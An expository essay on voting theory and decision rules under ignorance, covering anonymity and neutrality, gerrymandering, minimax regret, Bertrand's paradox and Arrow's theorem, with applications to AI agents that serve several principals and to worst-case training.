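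Giving all voters the same role is a fairly weak guarantee, because a small minority can still decide the outcome. Bartholdi and colleagues describe a university in which each person sits on one "row" committee and one "column" committee. If a whole row and a whole column agree, their choice wins, and otherwise the majority decides. With a hundred people in a ten-by-ten grid, 19 can outvote the other 81. No rule that gives all n voters the same role lets fewer than √n of them decide, but √n is only about 12,000 in an electorate of 140 million. A stronger requirement is that any pair of voters can take the place of any other pair. For most large electorates, majority rule is the only neutral and responsive rule that meets this requirement.

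Equitable rules can avoid ties for some even numbers of voters, which anonymous and neutral rules can't do. *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (Dhar, Mittal and Thomas, 2026) describes one for six voters and two candidates. Ten of the 20 possible trios win whenever their members agree, and each voter belongs to five of those ten. Nothing similar works for four voters. Exactly three of the six possible pairs would have to win, one from each way of splitting the voters two against two, and four voters can't equally share the six places in three pairs.

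Dhar and colleagues also ask when voters can have equal influence without having the same role. One measure of influence, the Banzhaf index, is a voter's chance of being decisive if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. A resolute rule can equalize this index for every number of voters except 2, 4 and 8. Another measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, is the chance that a voter turns a losing group into a winning one when voters join in random order. A resolute rule can equalize this index for any number of voters above 1 that isn't a power of 2.

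Xia's method satisfies all three axioms on every profile where any rule could. It starts from an anonymous and neutral rule that allows ties, such as adding up ranks, and picks one of the tied winners, choosing arbitrarily only on profiles where the three axioms cannot hold together. Xia proves that this is always possible, so no other way of breaking the same ties satisfies the axioms more often, however likely each profile is. *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2024) adds a certificate to each result, which records whether the axioms held and, if they did not, that no rule could have satisfied them on those ballots.

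This looks like the best option for large electorates, because exact symmetry is rare in them. If voters choose between two options by tossing coins, two voters tie half the time, a hundred tie about 8 per cent of the time, and a million tie about 0.08 per cent of the time. An AI agent that works for a married couple will therefore need a tie-breaking rule far more often than a national election does.

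### Grouping voters into districts

Under voting by equal counties, the result depends on who lives in which county. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, asks whether any rule avoids this, using a requirement from the economist Christopher Chambers. Applying the rule to everybody at once must give the same result as applying it within each district and then to the district results, counting each district's result once per resident. This must hold wherever the district boundaries are drawn.

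With four or more options, no rule for producing a group ranking meets this requirement together with anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto condition. With two options, one rule does, but it is almost useless. It ranks one option above the other if every voter does and otherwise declares a tie, so a single indifferent voter among a million is enough to produce a tie.

Richer information about preferences doesn't by itself remove the impossibility. If voters have preferences over lotteries and each maximizes expected utility, the impossibility starts at three options instead of four. It disappears if voters give numerical scores on a common scale, because the population-weighted average of the district averages equals the overall average. Mori's voters have no such scale. So a developer who averages ratings within each country and then across countries can avoid gerrymandering only by weighting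 each country by its number of raters and assuming that a rating of 7 means the same thing everywhere.

Dropping neutrality also helps when there are two options. Mori describes a rule under which the first option wins if anyone prefers it, and the second wins only if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the first. He interprets the rule as protecting the status quo.

### Unequal stakes and copied voters

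Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat a deployed AI system as an aggregation rule that takes a user's input X and the stated preferences P₁, …, Pₙ of the people and groups with a stake in the system, and returns an output. They doubt that anonymity is a sensible requirement here, because an AI system affects some people much more than others, and those most affected may deserve more weight. Anonymity is also too easy to satisfy, since a system can treat everyone alike by ignoring them all.

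One of their examples is a chatbot that helps school students find university courses. Its ten stakeholders are an education authority, the parents' associations and eight institutions, each of which wants prominence for its own agenda. If each stakeholder has one vote, the institutions have eight of the ten.

This objection is decisive against defining anonymity by exchanging preferences alone, but it doesn't rule out a modified form. In that form, each person's entry contains both her preferences and how much the decision affects her, and exchanging whole entries must leave the result unchanged. The rule can then favour people with more at stake, but not anyone by name. However, someone has to measure the stakes, and everyone affected has a reason to exaggerate their own.

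A system that ignores everyone does treat them equally, as the objection says, but that is a reason to add another axiom. May's theorem needs positive responsiveness for the same reason. Bachmann and colleagues suggest *participation*, which requires that nobody get a worse result by stating her preferences than by staying silent. A system that ignores everyone also satisfies this axiom, because stating preferences makes no difference. Their unanimity axiom rules it out by forbidding the system to return an output when all stakeholders prefer another available one.

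Applying anonymity also requires knowing how many voters there are. An AI agent can run as a thousand copies at once, and if each copy has a vote, whoever can afford the most copies wins. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, study this problem for people who vote online and can vote again by refreshing the page. They consider resolute rules that work for any number of voters, each with a strict ranking. Besides participation, they require *false-name-proofness*, meaning that a voter never gains by casting extra copies of her own ballot.

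Suppose an election already includes Kim's ballot and someone adds a copy. By false-name-proofness, Kim likes the old result at least as much as the new one. By participation, the added voter, who has the same preferences as Kim, likes the new result at least as much as the old one. Since Kim's ranking has no ties, the two results must be the same. The outcome therefore depends only on which ballots appear, not on how many people cast each one.

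Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that such a rule is always anonymous and never neutral. With two options, it must either ignore the ballots or work like Mori's rule, under which one vote for the protected option outweighs any number against it. Randomizing can restore neutrality, but the resulting rules respond only weakly to the votes. They report a 2008 result by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer on random rules that are anonymous, neutral and proof against a stronger form of false voting. The most responsive of these picks two options at random and elects whichever one everybody prefers. If voters disagree, it tosses a coin, even when the split is 999,999 to one.

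A rule that gives weight to the number of voters can't also prevent them from gaining influence by copying themselves. The protection has to come from outside the rule, by checking who is voting. For AI agents, it makes sense to give one vote to each principal, the person running the agents, so someone who runs a thousand agents should have the same single vote as someone who runs one. Charging for each vote, as some blockchain systems do, also discourages copies, but it gives more influence to people with more money.

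### Neutrality and irreversible acts

Suppose an AI agent manages an archive for three principals, and some of them want to delete it. Under a neutral rule, if a vote of two to one is enough to keep the archive, two to one is also enough to delete it. But deletion is permanent, whereas the principals can still delete the archive later if they keep it now. If one of them has misunderstood the question or might change her mind, a mistaken deletion does much more harm than a mistaken delay. That is a good reason to require unanimity only for deletion, even though such a rule isn't neutral.

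A defender of neutrality can answer that the principals know deletion is permanent and have voted accordingly, so a higher threshold for deletion counts its permanence twice. This is a fair reply if the principals are well informed. But a ballot that only ranks two options doesn't record how sure each voter is, and people who will need the archive later cannot vote.

A compromise is to require neutrality only among options of the same kind. The agent would then need the same majority to delete either of two archives, but a smaller majority could be enough to keep them. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* studies axioms that require equal treatment only within specified groups of voters and of options. These weaker axioms rule out a resolute rule that satisfies the Pareto condition only if some whole number, from 2 up to the size of the largest group of options, divides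 the size of every group of voters. They never rule one out for a committee with a single chair, because the chair forms a group of size 1.

Protecting the status quo also has drawbacks. If one objection is enough to block a change, an agent with a hundred principals will hardly ever change anything. Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects, as when a patient goes without treatment. Whoever decides which option counts as the status quo has a good deal of power over the result, so an AI agent shouldn't make that decision by itself. The higher bar should depend on something the principals can check, such as whether a backup of the archive exists.

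### Identical agents that have to act differently

Symmetry between agents can prevent them from coordinating even when they all want the same thing. Suppose that two copies of an AI agent face two tasks, A and B, and succeed only if they choose different ones. They follow the same rule, have the same information and can't communicate. If the rule is deterministic, they always choose the same task and fail. If each copy independently picks A with probability p, they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which has a maximum of ½ at p = ½.

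The symmetric-input principle also applies here. Exchanging the two copies leaves their situation unchanged but turns the outcome "one does A, the other does B" into a different outcome. A coin that both copies can see doesn't help, because they see the same side. With n copies and n tasks, the best chance that every task gets done is n!/nⁿ, which falls from about 22 per cent for three copies to 4 per cent for five.

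The remedy is to give the copies something that differs between them, such as serial numbers. The rule "number 1 takes A, number 2 takes B" then works every time. Requiring equal treatment here makes coordination much less reliable and does almost nothing for fairness, since it is hardly unfair to a copy that it always gets task B. Without serial numbers, copies that can detect a collision can choose at random again, and the chance that they still haven't separated after ten rounds is about one in a thousand.

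Serial numbers work only if the agents agree on what they mean, and agents from different developers may share no labels at all. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and colleagues addressed this problem with a training method called *other-play*. In their simplest example, two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine, but a separately trained partner will probably settle on a different one. Other-play therefore randomly relabels the partner's view of the game during training, using only relabellings that leave the rewards unchanged. Two players who aim for the nine levers then match one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11, so the agent learns to choose the tenth lever and get 0.9.

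The tenth lever is the only one that isn't interchangeable with another, just as c is the only such option when two voters rank the options abc and bac. Choosing c was absurd because both voters ranked it last, whereas both players are glad to get 0.9 from the tenth lever.

In 2021 Johannes Treutlein, Michael Dennis and colleagues showed that separate training runs can still settle on different policies that score equally well under other-play but fail when paired. They added a tie-breaking step that doesn't depend on how each developer labels the game. This step can help only where the policies differ in more than their labels. In 2022 Darius Muglich and colleagues built the symmetry into the agent's neural network, so its policy is equivariant and the agent doesn't have to learn this from relabelled games.

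## Symmetry between states when probabilities are unknown

Relabelling can apply to the possible states of the world as well as to voters and options. In a *decision under ignorance*, the agent has no idea how likely each state is. It seems to have no reason to treat the states differently, as it would if it knew their probabilities, so its choice shouldn't change when two states exchange names. Decision theorists have proposed four main rules for such decisions, which are all symmetric between states but can still select four different options.

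### Four rules

Write u(a, s) for the utility of option a in state s.

- **Laplace's rule** treats the n states as equally likely and maximizes the average utility, (1/n) Σₛ u(a, s).
- **Maximin**, from the statistician Abraham Wald, maximizes the worst outcome, minₛ u(a, s).
- **Hurwicz's rule**, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, maximizes α maxₛ u(a, s) + (1 − α) minₛ u(a, s). The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures optimism. Setting it to 0 gives maximin.
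- **Minimax regret**, from the statistician Leonard Savage, minimizes the largest *regret*. An option's regret in a state is the best utility available in that state minus the option's own utility there.

*Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) gives a payoff table on which such rules disagree. Suppose its rows are four crops, and a farmer new to the region doesn't know how likely a dry year is.

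| Crop | Dry year | Wet year | Average | Worst | Hurwicz, α = 0.35 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Maize | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.05 | 3 |
| Beans | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 2 | 3.75 | 2 |
| Millet | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Laplace's rule selects rice, maximin selects millet, Hurwicz's rule selects maize, and minimax regret selects beans. Millet has the largest regret because it yields 5 less than rice in a wet year.

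*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases. They agree, for example, when the best available utility is the same in every state. Regret is then a fixed number minus utility, so the option with the smallest maximum regret also has the best worst outcome.

### Milnor's axioms

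John Milnor compared the four rules axiomatically in a 1951 memorandum, *Games Against Nature*, and published the results in the book *Decision Processes*. None of the rules satisfies all of his axioms, as Suppes (1955) reported in a review of the book. In the table below, an asterisk marks the axioms that together single out a rule. *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) states these sets for the first three rules, and *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) discusses the set for minimax regret.

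| Axiom | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering: the ranking is complete and transitive | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* |
| Symmetry: the names of options and states don't matter | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* |
| Strong domination: an option that is better in every state ranks higher | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* |
| Continuity: a ranking that holds as utilities approach a limit also holds at the limit | Yes | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* |
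| Linearity: rescaling all utilities in the same way changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Yes |
| Row adjunction: adding an option doesn't change how the others rank | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | No |
| Special row adjunction: the same, if the new option isn't better than all the others in any state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes* |
| Column linearity: adding the same amount to every option in one state changes nothing | Yes* | No | No | Yes* |
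| Column duplication: adding a copy of a state changes nothing | No | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* |
| Convexity: a coin toss between two equally ranked options ranks no lower than either | Yes | Yes* | No | Yes* |

The axioms for Hurwicz's rule characterize a family of rules, one for each α, and the "no" for convexity applies only when α is above 0. If two options have utilities (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) in three states, each scores α. Tossing a fair coin between them gives expected utilities of (0, ½, ½), which score α/2.

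To see what column linearity requires, suppose the government promises every farmer 5 extra units of utility in a dry year, whatever she grows. The dry-year column becomes 6, 8, 7 and 9. Maximin now switches from millet to beans, and Hurwicz's rule switches from maize to rice, although the farmer gets the payment with any crop. A defender of maximin can reply that the payment insures her against drought, so if she grows millet, her worst outcome now comes in a wet year. This reply is fair if the numbers measure income, but much weaker if they are utilities that already reflect how much she minds being poor.

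Symmetry between states also restricts choice less than it seems to. Milnor's proofs assume that any utility could occur in any state, and Puppe and Schlag examine what happens without that assumption. Suppose a firm has two options, worth (0, 20) and (1, 10) in a recession and a boom respectively. Maximin selects the second, which gives up 10 in a boom to gain 1 in a recession. If every possible boom payoff is higher than every possible recession payoff, exchanging the two states would assign them payoffs that can't occur there, so the symmetry axiom doesn't constrain the choice. A rule that looks only at the boom then satisfies all the axioms for maximin and selects the first option. The usual argument that these axioms commit an agent to focusing on the worst state therefore requires some overlap between the payoffs possible in each state.

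### Splitting a state

Laplace's rule fails only column duplication. Gustafsson illustrates the failure with two options, (8, 2) and (1, 7). Their averages are 5 and 4, so the rule selects the first. Splitting the second state into two that differ in some trivial way, such as whether a coin in another town lands heads, changes the options to (8, 2, 2) and (1, 7, 7). Their averages are then 4 and 5, so the rule selects the second.

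The economist Ken Binmore regards this as fatal to Laplace's rule. Gustafsson replies that the objection proves too much, since it rules out every plausible rival as well. He shows that no rule for decisions under ignorance can satisfy all five of these conditions:

- **Symmetry.** If only two options are available, and one becomes the other when two states exchange outcomes, the agent is indifferent between them, provided that it considers neither state more probable.
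- **Indifference to splitting.** Splitting a state into two duplicates doesn't change how options rank.
- **Expansion consistency.** Adding an option doesn't change how the others rank. This is Milnor's row adjunction.
- **Transitivity.** The ranking is transitive, for indifference as well as for preference.
- **Strong dominance.** An option that is at least as good in every state and better in at least one is preferred.

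The proof builds up a choice among three options.

1. Start with a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 2). Each becomes the other when the states exchange outcomes, so by symmetry the agent is indifferent.
2. Split the second state, which gives a = (2, 1, 1) and b = (1, 2, 2). The agent is still indifferent, by indifference to splitting.
3. Add c = (2, 2, 1). By expansion consistency, a and b still rank equally.
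4. Now consider b and c without a. Exchanging the outcomes of the first and third states turns b into c, so symmetry makes them equal. By expansion consistency, they remain equal when a returns.
5. Since a equals b and b equals c, transitivity makes a equal to c. But c is better than a in the second state and the same in the other two, so strong dominance requires the agent to prefer c. This is a contradiction.

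Milnor's domination axiom avoids the contradiction because it applies only when one option is better in every state. But the same steps lead to a strange result, which Hurwicz proved in 1951 and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) presents in simplified form. With any lower utility m and higher utility M in place of 1 and 2, the proof shows that (M, m, m) and (M, M, m) rank equally. If n lies between m and M, then (M, n, m) is never worse than the first and never better than the second, so it must rank equally with both. Only the best and worst outcomes can therefore affect the ranking, so with a million states, a plan that succeeds in all but one ranks no higher than a plan that fails in all but one.

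*Leximin*, which refines maximin by comparing the next-worst outcomes when the worst ones tie, can reverse its preference when a state is split in two. It prefers (0, 3) to (2, 0), because 3 is more than 2. But if the first state is split, the options become (0, 0, 3) and (2, 2, 0), and leximin prefers the second, because their next-worst outcomes are 0 and 2. Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINthenMAX Decision Model*, instead breaks maximin's ties by comparing the best outcomes, ignoring everything in between. He proves that no other rule breaks more of these ties while satisfying symmetry, indifference to splitting and a weak form of dominance.

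### What to give up

Strong dominance is a bad axiom to give up. An agent that is indifferent between (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) may turn down a benefit that has no downside, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* reports a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect dominance. Yet maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret all violate the strong form. An agent that gives up transitivity instead may pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the option it started with.

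Gustafsson would give up indifference to splitting. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* also gives it up and proposes a replacement rule, which sorts each option's outcomes from worst to best, multiplies each by a fixed weight for its place in the order, and adds the results. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, (2, 1, 1) scores 1.2 and (2, 2, 1) scores 1.5, so the second option ranks higher, as strong dominance requires. Equal weights give Laplace's rule. The main weakness is that the axioms don't determine how the weights for four states should relate to the weights for three.

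This solution requires saying which list of states is the right one. Gustafsson suggests separating two states if and only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. He includes options that aren't available because otherwise a new option could create new states, which could change how the old options rank. As with his principle for outcomes, the drawback is a huge number of states. *Games Against Nature* (2010), a TU Delft lecture for engineers, favours Laplace's rule because it treats row adjunction as particularly important for its field and column duplication as not important at all.

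Assigning probabilities to the states, where possible, is a better way to avoid the conflict between the conditions. Suppose an agent gives each of two states a probability of ½. When the second state splits in two, each half gets ¼. Symmetry no longer applies to exchanging the first and third states, because the first is twice as probable as the third, so step 4 of the proof fails. Expected utility with these probabilities satisfies all five conditions.

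An agent with data can estimate the probabilities without counting states. *How to Pick a Model if You Must* (Whitmeyer 2026) gives axioms for an agent that has several models of the world, all of them possibly wrong. The axioms single out a rule under which the agent believes only the models that best fit what it observes and maximizes expected utility given those beliefs. Renaming a model or dividing its probability among identical copies makes no difference, since a copy fits the data as well as the original. A farmer with a century of rainfall records should therefore use them instead of the four rules, which are for people who have no records.

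### How an unchosen option changes minimax regret

Of the four rules, only minimax regret fails row adjunction. Suppose an agent chooses between (5, 0) and (0, 4), and then a third option, (−1, 7), becomes available.

| Option | Largest regret with two options | Largest regret with three |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 4 | 7 |
| (0, 4) | 5 | 5 |
| (−1, 7) | not available | 6 |

The agent first selects (5, 0), but switches to (0, 4) when the third option is added. The new option raises the best utility available in the second state from 4 to 7, which increases the regret of choosing (5, 0). An option that isn't best in any state can't have this effect, so adding a plainly inferior option never changes the choice.

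No probabilities could justify the second choice, because (0, 4) never has the highest expected utility. (5, 0) has a higher expected utility than (0, 4) if the probability of the first state is above 4/9, and (−1, 7) does if it is below 3/4. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes a similar case.

An agent that can randomize avoids this particular mistake. Choosing (5, 0) a third of the time and (−1, 7) otherwise gives an expected utility of 1 in the first state and about 4.7 in the second, which beats (0, 4) in both. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains such choices as a game against an imaginary opponent, Nature, who sets the probabilities to maximize the agent's expected regret. If the game has an equilibrium, the agent's choice maximizes expected utility for the probabilities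 Nature sets. In the example, Nature gives the first state a probability of 4/9 when there are two options and 7/13 when there are three, so the agent behaves as though the new option were evidence about which state is true.

The agent's choices can also form a cycle when options are offered in pairs. An example is x = (2, 1, 0), y = (0, 2, 1) and z = (1, 0, 2). With only two options, minimax regret selects the one with the larger maximum advantage over the other. It selects x over y, y over z and z over x, because in each pair the selected option's maximum advantage is 2 and the other's is 1. An agent that applies the rule separately to each pair could lose money a cent at a time, in the way described at the start.

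Minimax regret makes a choice depend on the menu of available options, which can be reasonable. Someone whose decisions others will judge in hindsight has reason to care about what else she could have done, and TU Delft recommends the rule to elected officials on these grounds. The economist Jörg Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses this kind of menu dependence as the behavioural sign that an agent lacks probabilities. But an AI agent's principal normally wants the best result and doesn't care how it compares with options she would have rejected.

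Maximin fails in a different way, by violating lottery independence. This axiom requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, not change which is preferred. *Statistical decisions under ambiguity* (Stoye, 2011) identifies it as the axiom that selects minimax regret over maximin. Between options with utilities (0, 10) and (4, 4) in two states, maximin selects (4, 4). But if a fair coin toss decides whether (10, 0) replaces the agent's choice, the expected utilities become (5, 5) and (7, 2), and maximin selects the mixture containing (0, 10).

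Minimax regret selects (0, 10) before the mixing and the mixture containing it afterwards. Mixing the same thing into both options halves the differences between them in each state, and regret depends only on those differences, so the largest regrets fall from 4 and 6 to 2 and 3. This form of independence compares the options on one menu with their mixtures on another, as Gulko and Leung make explicit, so it doesn't conflict with the rule's menu dependence.

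Adding a state can change the choice too. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) lets an agent add a residual state for possibilities it hasn't listed and multiply the regret in each state by how fully that state belongs on the list. In the earlier choice between (5, 0) and (0, 4), the agent might give the residual state a weight of 0.3 and judge that the second option could be up to 20 better there or up to 10 worse. The largest weighted regrets are then 6 for the first option and 5 for the second, so the agent now selects the second.

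### The principle of indifference and Bertrand's paradox

Laplace's rule relies on the *principle of indifference*, which gives states equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. For the red-and-blue token described earlier, symmetry gives each colour a probability of ½.

Symmetry between states is harder to apply to continuous quantities. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes of unknown size, with sides at most a metre long. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is under half a metre is ½. But such a cube has a volume under an eighth of a cubic metre, so if all volumes are equally likely, the chance is 1/8. The example gives no reason to be indifferent between lengths rather than between volumes.

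The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known case in 1889. Someone draws a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. How likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that fits exactly inside the circle? If the circle has radius 1, the chord is longer exactly when its midpoint is less than ½ from the centre. Three ways of choosing a chord at random give three answers:

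| What is equally likely | Reason | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of endpoints on the rim | From one corner of the triangle, the other end must land on the opposite third of the rim | 1/3 |
| Every distance from the centre | Half of the distances are below ½ | 1/2 |
| Every midpoint inside the circle | A circle of half the radius has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

In 1973 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that the problem has one answer. Its wording doesn't specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so the probabilities should stay the same if someone turns the circle, enlarges it or moves it slightly. Jaynes called such a set of changes a *transformation group*. If turning the circle makes no difference, the density of the chords' midpoints can depend only on their distance r from the centre. If enlarging it makes no difference either, the density must be proportional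 to a power of r, and if moving it also makes no difference, the density must be proportional to 1/r. Since a thin ring at distance r has an area proportional to r, the two factors cancel, so every distance is equally likely and the answer is ½. Jaynes and a colleague tested this by throwing straws onto a circle drawn on the floor, and the results of 128 throws agreed.

That experiment also shows the limits of the argument. When someone throws straws from a distance, moving the circle slightly makes no difference because they can't aim that precisely. But someone who picks the endpoints by spinning a pointer at the centre moves the pointer with the circle, and gets 1/3. In 2015 Alon Drory showed that Jaynes's method can produce any of the three answers, because the same symmetries take different mathematical forms under different procedures for choosing the chord. Bertrand's wording doesn't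 specify which transformations apply. Jaynes's method can help derive probabilities from knowledge of the procedure, but it can't replace that knowledge.

### Training for the worst case

Developers face a decision under ignorance when they train an agent without knowing which situations it will meet. Maximin is a poor guide if some of those situations are impossible. In 2020 Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues pointed out that an adversary rewarded for making an agent fail can build mazes with no way out, from which the agent learns nothing. They instead rewarded the adversary for the agent's regret, which is zero in an impossible maze because no other policy would have done better.

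In 2025 Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues applied minimax regret to *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. In one of their tests, a simulated mouse has to reach cheese that lies in the same corner of nearly every training maze. A mouse that always runs to that corner gets a high average score, so training on average performance may never correct it. But its regret is large in the rare mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, and minimax regret gives a rare maze as much weight as a common one. Regret-based training methods produced the intended behaviour more reliably than training on randomly drawn mazes, though they didn't always succeed.

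The method gives no weight to how common each maze is, even when the developer knows. Like minimax regret in general, it also violates strong dominance. In 2024 Michael Beukman, Samuel Coward and colleagues showed that if some mazes leave the agent with regret it can't reduce, for example because it can't see something it needs to know, training can stall while the agent still does badly in other mazes, because improving there wouldn't lower the maximum regret. They proposed holding the worst-case regret fixed and continuing to reduce regret elsewhere. The method is also menu-dependent. Regret compares the agent with the best policy available, which developers usually have to estimate, so a stronger comparison policy can change which behaviour the training favours.

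Worst-case training without regret is also used for language models. In 2025 Zaiyan Xu, Sushil Vemuri and colleagues trained models to minimize the largest loss over possible preference data close to the data they had, so that the models would perform better when users' preferences differ from those of the original raters. This method has the same form as maximin and violates column linearity in the same way. If the raters in one group often contradict each other, every model has a high loss on their comparisons, and training may concentrate on that group even when it could improve results much more for another. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would correct this, but it would turn the method into minimax regret, and the developer would have to estimate those lowest losses.

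## Independence from the other options on offer

Adding an option that isn't chosen can change which option is chosen under minimax regret, and the same is true of many voting rules. Several different conditions forbid this. More than one has been called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which has caused a good deal of confusion.

The *Borda count* shows how they differ. On each ballot, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose three voters rank the options abc, best first, and two rank them bca.

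| Ballots | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three abc, two bca | 6 | 7 | 2 | b |
| The same voters after c withdraws | 3 | 2 | – | a |
| Three abc, two bac | 8 | 7 | 0 | a |

### Four conditions

- **Arrow's independence.** The collective ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two. Borda fails because moving c from second place to last on two ballots puts a ahead of b, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b.
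- **Contraction consistency.** If a rule chooses an option from a larger menu, it still chooses that option when unchosen options disappear. Borda fails because b loses once c withdraws.
- **Constant choice ratios.** The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed this condition in 1959 for choices that involve chance. The ratio between the probability of choosing x and the probability of choosing y is the same on every menu that contains both.
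- **Independence of clones.** *Clones* are options that stand next to each other on every ballot, as b and c do here. Adding a clone of an option doesn't change whether that option or one of its clones wins, or which other option wins. Borda fails because c's entry takes the victory from a and gives it to b.

John Nash used contraction consistency in his theory of bargaining, and Herman Chernoff used it in statistics. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) warn against confusing it with Arrow's condition, which shares its older name, "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

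A rule can satisfy Arrow's independence condition without satisfying contraction consistency, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow originally stated his condition for menus, so that a group's choice from a menu may depend only on how the voters rank the options on that menu. A Borda count that recalculates points after each withdrawal satisfies this version, because rankings of c no longer count once c withdraws, but it fails contraction consistency. If officials keep the original points instead, b still leads a by 7 to 6 after c withdraws, and removing a loser never changes the winner. This method satisfies contraction consistency but fails Arrow's independence, because the result between a and b still depends on where voters ranked c.

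Arrow may have confused his independence condition with contraction consistency. He defended his condition with the example of a candidate who dies after the vote. On the natural reading, nobody's preferences change and only the set of candidates shrinks, so the example supports contraction consistency. Bengt Hansson made this criticism in 1973, though others have defended Arrow.

A rule can also satisfy independence of clones without keeping ratios constant. Suppose one of the two voters who prefer b changes her ballot to cba, and the group elects the first choice on a ballot drawn at random. With all three options, a has a 3/5 chance, and b and c have 1/5 each. If the clone c withdraws, a still has 3/5 but b has 2/5, so the ratio of a's chance to b's falls from 3:1 to 3:2.

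A lottery with fixed weights of 3 for a and 2 each for b and c keeps the ratio of a to b at 3:2, but adding c cuts a's chance from 3/5 to 3/7. Constant ratios create a serious problem when two options are nearly identical. A commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus would drive only a third of the time after the company painted half its buses blue.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of ranking three or more options satisfies all of these conditions, if the number of voters is finite:

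- **Unrestricted domain.** The method gives a result for every possible profile.
- **Social ordering.** The result is a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- **Pareto condition.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Nondictatorship.** There is no voter whose every preference between two options is also the group's, whatever the others want.
- **Arrow's independence.**

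Because the group chooses from every menu by the same ranking, social ordering builds in contraction consistency.

Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, assumes all the conditions except nondictatorship and finds a dictator in four steps.

1. If every voter ranks b either first or last, so does the group. Suppose instead that the group ranks some option a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as some option c. Let every voter move c above a without moving b. Since b is at one end of every ballot, nobody's ranking of b against a or c changes, so by independence the group's doesn't either. By transitivity, the group ranks a at least as high as c. But everyone now prefers c to a, which contradicts the Pareto condition.
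2. Start with b last on every ballot, and let the voters move it to first place one at a time. The group ranks b last at the start and first at the end. Some voter, say Vera, is the first whose move takes b off the bottom, and by step 1 it goes straight to the top.
3. Now let Vera rank a above b and b above c. Voters who moved before her keep b first, those after her keep b last, and all of them rank a and c however they like. Everyone ranks a against b as they did just before Vera's move, when b was last, so the group prefers a to b. Everyone ranks b against c as they did just after her move, when b was first, so the group prefers b to c. By transitivity it prefers a to c, whatever the other voters think. So Vera decides between any two options other than b.
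4. The same argument with c in b's place produces a voter who decides between a and b. That voter must be Vera, because her move in step 2 changed the group's ranking of those two. She is therefore a dictator.

*From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) shows that independence and the Pareto condition imply neutrality when preferences are strict, even though neutrality isn't among the premises. The group must therefore decide every pair of options by the same method, using only the votes for and against, which is the restriction on information that Sen criticized. With three voters, only eight methods remain. Three are dictatorships. The others are majority rule, a rule that sides with the minority unless everyone agrees, and three rules that each reverse one particular voter's preference unless everyone agrees. Each of these five produces a cycle on some profile.

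The theorem requires a finite number of voters. Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, gives another short proof and notes that with infinitely many voters there need not be an individual dictator.

Any four of the five conditions are compatible. Majority rule satisfies all but social ordering, and Borda satisfies all but independence. A fixed ranking that ignores the ballots fails only the Pareto condition. Majority rule also satisfies the other four conditions on many restricted domains, for example when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are *single-peaked*. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line so that each voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite, in either direction. The five ballots in the example are single-peaked along the line a, b, c, and majority rule ranks the options in that order.

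### Spoilers and strength of preference

Most of the dispute has been about independence. One argument for it is that a group comparing a and b needs information only about preferences between a and b. Arrow added that nobody can observe preferences among options that aren't feasible. The political scientist Gerry Mackie replies that this justifies ignoring how American voters in 2000 ranked Abraham Lincoln, but not how they ranked Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot against George W. Bush and Al Gore.

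Independence also prevents some kinds of manipulation. If two of the three voters who prefer a pretend to like c second best, the Borda points become 6 for a, 5 for b and 4 for c, and their favourite wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borda responded to this problem by saying that he had designed his scheme for honest people.

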